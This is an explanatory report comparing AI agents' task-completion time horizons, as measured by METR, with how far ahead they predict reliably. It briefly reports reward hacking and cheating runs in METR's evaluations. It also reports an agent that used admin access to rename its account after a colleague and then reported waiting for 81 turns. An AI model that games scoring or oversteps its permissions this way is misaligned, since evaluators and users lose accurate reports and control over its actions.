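# Measuring how far ahead AI agents can predict reliably, compared with how long a task they can complete

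## Two kinds of horizon

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and acting again. Most current agents are large language models with tools for running commands, opening web pages and sending messages. This section distinguishes two horizons for such an agent: the length of the task it can finish, and how far ahead it can predict the consequences of its own actions before the predictions become too poor to act on.

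METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the standard measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete, called the *time horizon*. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines this as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the time horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with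 a 50% chance of success. METR is still extending the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

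There is no settled name or standard test for how far ahead a system can predict reliably. In this report, *prediction horizon* means the furthest ahead that a system's predictions about consequences still meet a stated reliability threshold, which is the level of accuracy below which nobody should act on them.

Several older terms sound similar but mean something else. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Planning Horizon*, uses that phrase for how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its actions. An agent that considers fifty steps but predicts only the first three correctly has a planning horizon of fifty and a prediction horizon of three. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) criticize the field's loose terminology and reserve "horizon" for the number of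 sequential decisions a task requires. They also exclude robotic manipulation and time-series forecasting as off-topic. Researchers in both fields measure how far ahead predictions stay accurate, so the split between literatures may be one reason why no common test has emerged.

### One run, and the words for describing it

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository through the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after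 22 minutes and 98 agent actions, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Only two of the 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

*Lookahead* is the distance between the moment of a prediction and the outcome it concerns. In this run, if the agent predicts when it sends its message that a reply will arrive within five turns, its lookahead is five turns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based prediction for agents, explains that shallow lookahead takes little computation but misses later outcomes, while a deep search covers exponentially more possible futures and takes correspondingly more computation.

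A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what follows from an action, which lets the agent plan or learn without touching the real environment, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) puts it. In the chat example, a sound world model would predict that renaming an account changes a label and brings the real Alex Turner no closer. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the one-step version in symbols:

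$$P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \int \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, T(ds_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $\Omega$ gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in that state. Summing over all possible next states gives the probability of each next observation, $o_{t+1}$. A world model approximates this distribution without carrying out the action. However, a language model usually works from a description of the state in its prompt, which may omit a fact that the prediction depends on, such as who the agent is chatting with.

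The equation covers a single step. To predict further ahead, a system can use each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, forming a chain called a *rollout*. The agent might predict that the message reaches Alex, Alex replies with an address, the copy succeeds and the server starts. Each prediction depends on the one before, so a mistake about the recipient makes the rest unreliable.

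An agent runs in *open loop* when it acts or predicts without seeing new observations, for example when it writes ten commands into a script and runs them all without reading the output. It runs in *closed loop* when it reads the output of each command before choosing the next. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. If a calibrated agent gives each of a hundred messages an 80% chance of getting a reply, about eighty of them should get one.

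### How the two quantities come apart

A long time horizon does not require a long prediction horizon. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. No programmer could predict all of that work from the start. The programmer only needs to predict that a certain change will make a certain test pass, run the test, and revise.

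A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to predict how environments respond, examined runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. For turns in which the model wrote down what it expected to happen next, the paper compared that prediction with the real response. The two matched in 69.9% of these turns before a round of reinforcement learning and in 78.3% after it. Turns without an explicit prediction were not counted, so the rate over all turns could be different. Suppose that a step works whenever the prediction behind it is right, and that errors are independent. At 78.3%, ten steps in open loop would all work about 9% of the time. An agent in closed loop that notices and repairs every mistake would finish the same ten steps in about thirteen attempts on average, without predicting any further ahead.

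Some systems are designed to predict one step ahead, act, and then check the result. WorldEvolver, the system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), drafts an action, recalls what followed similar actions earlier, and predicts the next observation. The agent sees that prediction only if the world model's confidence passes a threshold. It then chooses an action, carries it out, and compares the real observation with the predicted one. A mismatch leads to new rules for later predictions.

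The time horizon itself also provides indirect evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes its growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, neither of which requires predicting further ahead. *WMLLM* (2026), which summarizes recent benchmarks of language models as world models, reports strong prediction at short range but limited consistency at long range unless the model has extra structure or supervision. The two findings are consistent, but they come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two horizons.

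An agent that observes the results of its actions does not always correct its mistakes. In the Alex Turner run, the agent received an observation after every action, yet 81 turns of silence did not change its behavior. This seems to be common among failures. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that evidence against the original error appeared before the failure in 72%, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation without a human check of agreement, and the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover. The result is still a good reason to doubt that observation alone produces correction. Some actions also cannot be undone, such as the message the agent sent, although it could have restored the account name.

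The opposite case, good foresight with little ability to act, is easier to picture. A weather model predicts days ahead but takes no actions. A language model that gives well-calibrated probabilities for elections three months away may have no tools, or may lose its place in a web form. Even a model with tools can fail for reasons other than poor foresight. METR's January note reports that time horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, for reasons such as poor perception. A model that misreads the screen will fail even if it can predict what each button does.

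In real work, the tasks that AI models can complete reliably may be only minutes long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, draws on figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These figures measure only task completion, not how far ahead the models can predict. A model that reliably completes only tasks of a few minutes in such a setting could still be skilled at forecasting events months away.

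### Units, and why they do not convert

Part of the confusion between the two horizons comes from the units. Researchers count whatever their setting makes easy to count.

| Unit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Minutes or hours that a skilled person needs for the task | About 110 minutes, o3's time horizon in 2025 |
| Agent steps (actions, turns) | Actions by the agent, each with the observation that follows | 98 in the Alex Turner run |
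| Moves in a game | Turns by a player; in chess, "one move" can also mean a turn by each side | A chess program that searches four moves ahead |
| Tokens | Words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes | Over 20 million in runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business |
| Calendar time | Time that passes in the world, whoever is working | 22 minutes for the Alex Turner run; three months for an election forecast |

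A run can be long in one unit and short in another. Wang and colleagues point out that Vending-Bench runs use millions of tokens on simple decisions, and that the Alex Turner run took many turns and minutes, but only its two outside changes mattered. They conclude that no single step count defines a long task.

Step counts can also mislead because a run may take more steps than the task requires. An agent that fails repeatedly may take eighty steps on a task that requires twenty. Anyone who measures difficulty by the length of the agent's logs will therefore rate a task as harder when the agent performs worse. Human working time avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent's run. The required number of steps also depends on the environment, since an agent that is allowed to write a whole script at once needs fewer steps than one that must type each command.

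The *required lookahead* is how far ahead an agent must see to make the right choice now, and it is distinct from both numbers. Getting Alex Turner's answer directly would have taken a handful of operations, but the agent used 98. To avoid the choice that sent the run wrong, the agent needed to look only one step ahead and see that the new account name would not help it reach him.

Converting steps into days requires knowing how long each step takes, which depends on the environment. The Alex Turner run averaged about one action every 13 seconds, or about 6,400 a day. In a real office, though, sending a message and waiting for the answer might be one action that takes a day, and a simulated business might let the agent skip to the next morning with one command. Similarly, the doctor in the textbook's example plans two stages, a test and then a treatment, whether the laboratory takes an hour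 or a week.

Even when the pace is known, the difficulty of prediction depends on what changes along the way. The contents of a folder are easy to predict after a thousand idle steps if no other program or person touches it, while a busy market may be hard to predict even one step ahead. A "prediction horizon of 20" is therefore meaningless without a unit and a setting, such as 20 commands in a terminal where nothing else writes to the disk.

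### The order of work

To measure a prediction horizon, testers first need to define what the system predicts, in which environment and unit, and how good a prediction must be to count. Changing any of these later changes the measured horizon. Before the main tests, they also need a model of how reliability decays with distance. They can test only a limited number of distances, so they need a justified way to estimate reliability at the distances in between, and the model also helps determine which distances are worth testing.

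The next step after the tests is to check whether the agent uses its predictions at all, since it may well not. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many language-model agents tend not to call a world model even when it would improve their foresight, and that this tendency grows with the scale or capability of the language model. Such an agent could have access to predictions that stay reliable for twenty steps and act as if it had none. The last step is to report the prediction horizon with its unit, environment, threshold and uncertainty, next to a time horizon for the same agent with the same tools.

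## What a task-length horizon measures and what it leaves out

For most of 2026, METR used a version of its test called Time Horizon 1.1, which contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. This version, introduced in January, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version (METR, 2026).

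### From task results to a horizon

METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them completing each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for these.

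METR then gives the agent the same instructions and tools and runs it about six times on each task. A program marks every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent passes the scoring program without doing the intended work.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

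$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The fit produces two numbers for each agent: $h$, the position of the curve, and $\beta$, its steepness. METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

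$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the expression in brackets is one quarter.

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 75% of runs on tasks that take people 30 minutes and in 25% of runs on tasks that take them eight hours. The curve works with ratios of time, so the 50% horizon is two hours, which is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of eight hours. The steepness $\beta$ is about 0.79, and the 80% horizon is $120 \times (1/4)^{1/0.79}$, or about 21 minutes. The same agent therefore has a time horizon of two hours or 21 minutes, depending on the success rate used. Real models show a similar gap. In METR's original paper, their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

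Among tasks near its 50% horizon in length, a model may always complete some and always fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some property other than length must make certain two-hour tasks easy for the model and others impossible. The amount of foresight a task requires could be one such property, but the time horizon averages over all of them.

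### The latest values

METR's January note estimated the task-length horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To get the interval, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

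In May, METR reported a task-length horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relying on a report by the news site The Decoder, says that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

How METR scores cheating can affect a model's estimated horizon even more than the choice of tasks does. Its June estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest.

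Kinniment and colleagues extended the range in November by adding longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is rounded and second-hand, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

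### How far the choices move the numbers

The shape of the fitted curve has a large effect on the horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across the reasonable alternative curves that METR tried, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

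The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Excluding them lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects the drop of almost five hours came from a handful of machine-learning problems in the public group that the model was unusually good at.

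The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise could lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead accounted for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the published values are not necessarily too high.

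A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. When METR compared groups on issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour task in METR's set is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do in that time.

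Outside software, the differences are larger still. METR's January note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In some settings the method may not work at all. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The January note gives no explanation for this.

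Results from real research work are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates on different tasks, so they do not directly contradict METR's results, but they show that agents can have a week-long horizon on METR's tasks and still fail most half-day tasks elsewhere. Naam attributes the gap partly to selection, because tasks that a program can score tend to be tidier than real work.

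### Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

METR assumes in fitting its curve that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. On that assumption, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is the same improvement as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

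They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that they required never to fall as tasks get longer. All the models share this curve, so it describes the tasks rather than any single AI. Their fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. It draws on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together.

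The resulting curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were roughly equally hard for AI models, even though the longest took people 15 times as long as the shortest. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by fitting the curves without some task families and then predicting the results on those families. Both of their versions had better average scores than the straight-line model on all 12 measures.

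The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the new curves nearly coincide, so the paper gives no reason to discard recent estimates. Estimates of longer horizons still call for caution, because week-long tasks may not follow the pattern of hour-long tasks, and another flat stretch could make a large jump in the time horizon mean little.

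Nguyen and Fithian also list questions to ask before treating a time horizon as a measure of capability. Their analysis addresses two of them, whether human time predicts AI success and whether the same multiple of human time means the same thing everywhere on the scale. They assume that the tasks are representative, that a single difficulty score per task is enough, and that human time captures what the tester wants to know. The last assumption is doubtful for a tester interested in foresight.

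### Why a long task may need little foresight

METR's tasks are self-contained, and many let an agent check its own work as it goes, as in the debugging example earlier.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent's proposed fix for a bug is right 30% of the time. If it must submit its first idea, it succeeds in 30% of runs. If it can try up to ten independent ideas and run a reliable test after each one, it succeeds in 97%. Its success rate more than triples, although it is no better at predicting which fix will work.

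The original paper's claim that agents have become better at adapting to mistakes draws on 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's. These counts suggest that agents got better at reacting to errors, but give no comparable sign that they got better at anticipating them. The counts do not show that planning got worse, because the samples are small and o1 was failing on harder tasks.

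*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also reports that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information themselves. The researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. This fits the idea that agents rely heavily on feedback, but the factors combine so many difficulties that the result cannot separate the effect of prediction from the rest. Performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

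A short task can require more lookahead than a long one. A programmer may take ten minutes to choose a database layout whose flaws appear three weeks later. Another may spend eight hours speeding up a program by making one change at a time and measuring each, without having to predict much beyond the next measurement.

METR's November update includes some tasks where the work can't be checked quickly. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing a good evaluation involves predicting what researchers will learn from running it. The models may have failed because they predicted this poorly, but a lack of taste or of knowledge about METR's needs could also explain the result.

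### Planning one step or the whole task

A more controlled experiment shows how little a success rate can reveal about planning. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language-model agent to use databases and search tools to answer questions, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. A step-by-step agent calls one tool, reads the result and decides on the next call. A full-plan agent writes out every call before making the first, and plans again only if a call fails.

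The study used about 3,000 questions and four language models, with three runs of each combination. Both kinds of agent had the same tools, examples and call limit, so they differed mainly in how far they planned before acting.

Neither method was consistently more accurate. On one set of database questions, GPT-4.1-mini got 80.4% right with a full plan and 80.6% step by step. There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash did better with a full plan on another database set (84.5% against 69.1%), while Qwen3-235B did better step by step on a set of combined search questions (61.5% against 51.7%). Questions that needed longer chains of calls were harder for both methods, and in most comparisons the extra length did not hurt one more than the other. The clearest difference was in token use, with full plans typically using a third to a half as many tokens.

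Constant feedback also had a drawback. On the combined search questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of cases when it worked step by step and in 5.9% when it used full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that rewriting the whole remaining plan pushes a model to change its approach, while choosing only the next step makes it easy to try the same thing again.

The near-equal scores make it hard to infer foresight from success. An agent that chooses one call at a time can be as accurate as one that plans the whole sequence, so accuracy doesn't show which kind of planning an agent used. It also doesn't show how good a full plan was, because an agent could write a bad plan, hit an error and recover. To measure the plan's quality, a tester would have to score the first plan before the agent received any feedback.

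Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with fairly stable tools and data, and think that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory or highly uncertain work. The agent can also recover easily from mistakes in these tasks, because a failed search uses some tokens but leaves the database unchanged. The result is therefore weak evidence about work in which an early mistake sends an email, deletes a file or spends money.

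### What the measure does well

METR built the time horizon to track how fast AI capabilities grow, and many errors in individual values matter less for that purpose. The 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a more than 3,000-fold increase. Doubling or halving one model's value barely changes a trend of that size. In the January note, METR stands by the slope of the trend as the main result, but not by any model's exact value.

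An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, even though the horizons themselves changed much more. But most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and if those estimates are systematically wrong, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

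Longer tasks also plausibly demand more foresight. METR uses "long task" to mean one piece of work whose parts depend on one another, not a thousand one-hour maths problems that many people could solve in parallel. A poor early decision in a long task can therefore spoil hours of later effort. Agents also work under token and time limits, which rule out endless trial and error. An agent that regularly completes week-long projects under those conditions probably avoids at least some bad early decisions, which may require prediction.

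METR's method can be adapted to test whether agents fail because of poor foresight. Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as one case of a general recipe: estimate how hard each task is for AI models, relate that difficulty to an outside label such as human time, and express each model's ability in the label's units. A tester could also label tasks by how far ahead they require an agent to look, then compare tasks that take people equally long. If agents failed more often as the required lookahead grew, poor foresight would be a plausible cause. The test would still count completed tasks. Measuring the predictions themselves requires a standard for when a prediction is good enough to act on.

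## Deciding when a prediction is reliable enough to act on

Setting that standard involves two choices: how to score a prediction, and how high the score must be before anyone acts on it. Let $R(\ell)$ be the reliability of a system's predictions at lookahead $\ell$, averaged over the situations a tester cares about, on a scale where higher is better. At a reliability threshold $\alpha$, the prediction horizon is

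$$H(\alpha) = \max\{L : R(\ell) \ge \alpha \text{ for every } \ell \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L\}$$

The prediction horizon is the largest $L$ such that reliability is at least $\alpha$ at every lookahead up to $L$. If reliability is below $\alpha$ even one step ahead, the horizon is zero. If it is at least $\alpha$ at every lookahead tested, the test gives only a lower bound on the horizon.

The condition covers every shorter lookahead because reliability does not always fall steadily. A program that predicts the load on an office server might do well one hour ahead, badly at 12 hours and well again at 24, because load tends to be similar at the same time each day. Its horizon ends before reliability drops, somewhere short of 12 hours. The 24-hour prediction may still be useful by itself, but a 24-hour plan also depends on the 12-hour prediction.

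Control engineers use "prediction horizon" differently, to mean the length of the window over which a controller plans (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024, *How long is long enough?*). This is a planning horizon in the sense described earlier.

### Error, skill and the weather precedent

The most direct score is the distance between the predicted state and the real one. A prediction counts as reliable while its error stays within a tolerance, such as ten centimetres for the position of a robot arm. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, this leads to a well-known formula, which Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives as

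$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{k\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the initial error, $\delta$ is the tolerance, $k$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, reducing that error extends the horizon only modestly. In 1982 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that small errors in weather forecasts double in about two days. At that rate, if the tolerance is 100 times the initial error and $k$ is 1, the horizon is about 13 days. Making the initial measurements ten times more accurate adds less than a week to the horizon.

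State error is easy to compute for positions and temperatures, and it shows which variable was predicted wrongly. It works poorly for text, because two terminal outputs with different timestamps may differ harmlessly in many characters, while one wrong digit in an account number can send money to a stranger. The error tolerance is also arbitrary until someone bases it on the decision that depends on the prediction.

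An accurate prediction may also be one that anybody could have made. If 95% of an agent's commands succeed, a predictor that forecasts success every time is right 95% of the time and has no skill. To measure skill, a tester compares the system's predictions with a simple reference forecast like this one. The comparison is worthwhile whatever other score the tester uses.

Weather forecasters already define a horizon this way. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, define it as the lead time at which a forecast stops beating climatology, the range of weather that past years had at the same time of year. Their forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which ran its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions to get a distribution of outcomes. They scored each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score:

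$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge x_{\text{obs}}]\big)^2\,dx$$

For a temperature forecast, $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most $x$. The second term is zero below the observed temperature and one at or above it. A perfect forecast scores zero, while vague forecasts and confident forecasts of the wrong value score worse.

Buizza and Leutbecher scored 107 weather forecasts, each 32 days long, that started between July 2012 and July 2013. They compared the forecasts with a set of 100 weather sequences from the previous 20 years, and placed the horizon where the forecasts' advantage was no longer statistically significant at the 99% level. For conditions at a particular place and moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days, somewhat longer than the two weeks that earlier researchers had thought possible.

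The same model's horizon depended on what it was predicting. For temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, the horizon was 23 days in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics and 16.5 days in the southern. The horizon was longer for averages over time, by about half a day for each day of averaging. Correcting the model's systematic errors extended the horizon for tropical temperatures from 12.5 days to 22. When forecasts were still skilful on the last day they could check, Buizza and Leutbecher reported only that the horizon was longer than that. The gain from averaging probably has a counterpart for AI agents, since it may be easier to predict whether a build will pass by Friday than to predict the exact output of the fortieth command.

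Using this definition to decide when to act has two problems. First, the horizon depends partly on how many forecasts the tester has, since a larger sample makes smaller advantages statistically significant. For one southern-hemisphere variable, the horizon was 19 days with all 107 forecasts and 16.5 days with 28 of them. Second, a 19-day forecast may beat climatology and still be far too weak to justify moving a harvest.

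### Ranking the available actions

An agent choosing between two actions mainly needs to know which is better. Suppose a model predicts that one supplier will deliver in 5 days and another in 7, and the real times are 9 and 12. The agent still picks the faster supplier, even though both predictions are badly wrong. If the model instead predicts 9.4 and 9.5 days and the real times are 9.5 and 9.4, the agent picks the slower supplier, even though each prediction is off by only 0.1 days. Reliability can therefore also mean the share of cases in which the model ranks the available actions correctly.

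This score comes closest to measuring what an agent uses predictions for, and errors that affect all the options equally don't lower it. But it depends heavily on which options the tester includes, because telling a sensible action from a random one, the comparison behind the plannable range, is easier than telling two sensible actions apart. A simple count of correct rankings also treats the supplier mistake above, which loses a tenth of a day, the same as a mistake that loses a month. Testers can correct for that by recording how much the agent loses from each wrong choice.

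### When planning less far ahead works better

Testers can also measure only the agent's results, without checking individual predictions. They let the agent plan one step ahead, then two, then three, and find the point where planning further stops improving the results. With a perfect model and unlimited computation, planning further should never hurt. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* why it can hurt when the model is inaccurate.

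An agent can estimate a model of its environment from limited data, then compute the policy that would be best if the model were true. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It therefore plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, and a higher $\gamma$ means planning further. A separate, fixed factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, determines how much later rewards count when evaluating the policy. An agent evaluated over 100 steps may still do best by planning over three.

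A higher discount factor $\gamma$ can make an agent overfit to errors in its model. When $\gamma$ is zero, only the immediate reward matters. If the agent knows those rewards and no two actions tie, only one policy can be best, whatever the model predicts about later states. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of these candidates never falls. In an environment with ten states and two actions, it grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The agent picks the candidate that looks best in its model, and with more candidates, that policy is more likely to look good only because of an error.

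Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{q}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The bound holds with probability at least $1-q$. The left-hand term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the evaluation does, and it disappears when $\gamma$ equals $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the loss from model error, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. Their sum is usually lowest at an intermediate $\gamma$, which rises as data accumulate, so the agent should plan further ahead.

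Experiments on 1,000 random environments of this size fit the theory. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ at 0.99, which corresponds to about 100 steps, the best planning factor averaged no more than about 0.65, or roughly three steps, and rose as the agent received more data. To choose $\gamma$ without knowing the true environment, Jiang and colleagues estimated a model from two thirds of the data, planned with it, and scored the plan on a model estimated from the remaining third. This method came close to the best fixed value at every amount of data, although scores from small validation sets can be biased.

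These environments are tiny and artificial, so the three-step figure does not apply to software agents. The mechanism is more general, and the criterion is appealing because it measures whether looking further ahead improves the agent's results. But it does not isolate the quality of the predictions. In another experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate depth again gave the best results, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. An agent that performs best at a depth of five may therefore have predictions that are good for 20 steps but too little computation to use them.

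### Setting the threshold from the stakes

No scoring method determines how high $\alpha$ should be. That depends on what happens after a right or wrong prediction. Suppose acting brings a benefit $B$ if the prediction is right and a cost $C$ if it is wrong, while doing nothing brings zero. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, acting is worthwhile on average when $pB - (1-p)C > 0$, which rearranges to

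$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If acting on a wrong prediction does as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, acting is worthwhile on average when the prediction is more than 50% likely to be correct. If the harm is 20 times the good, that threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95.2%.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of ruining the prediction, reliability at lookahead $L$ is $0.99^L$. When acting on a wrong prediction would do as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, the threshold is one half, so the agent can act on predictions up to 68 steps ahead ($0.99^{68}$ is about 0.505, and $0.99^{69}$ is just below 0.5). When the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the limit is four steps. The table gives other cases, along with the horizons for a system that makes a tenth as many errors per step.

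| Cost relative to benefit | Threshold | Horizon at 99% per step | Horizon at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 160 steps | 1,608 steps |
| Equal | 50% | 68 steps | 692 steps |
| 4 times | 80% | 22 steps | 223 steps |
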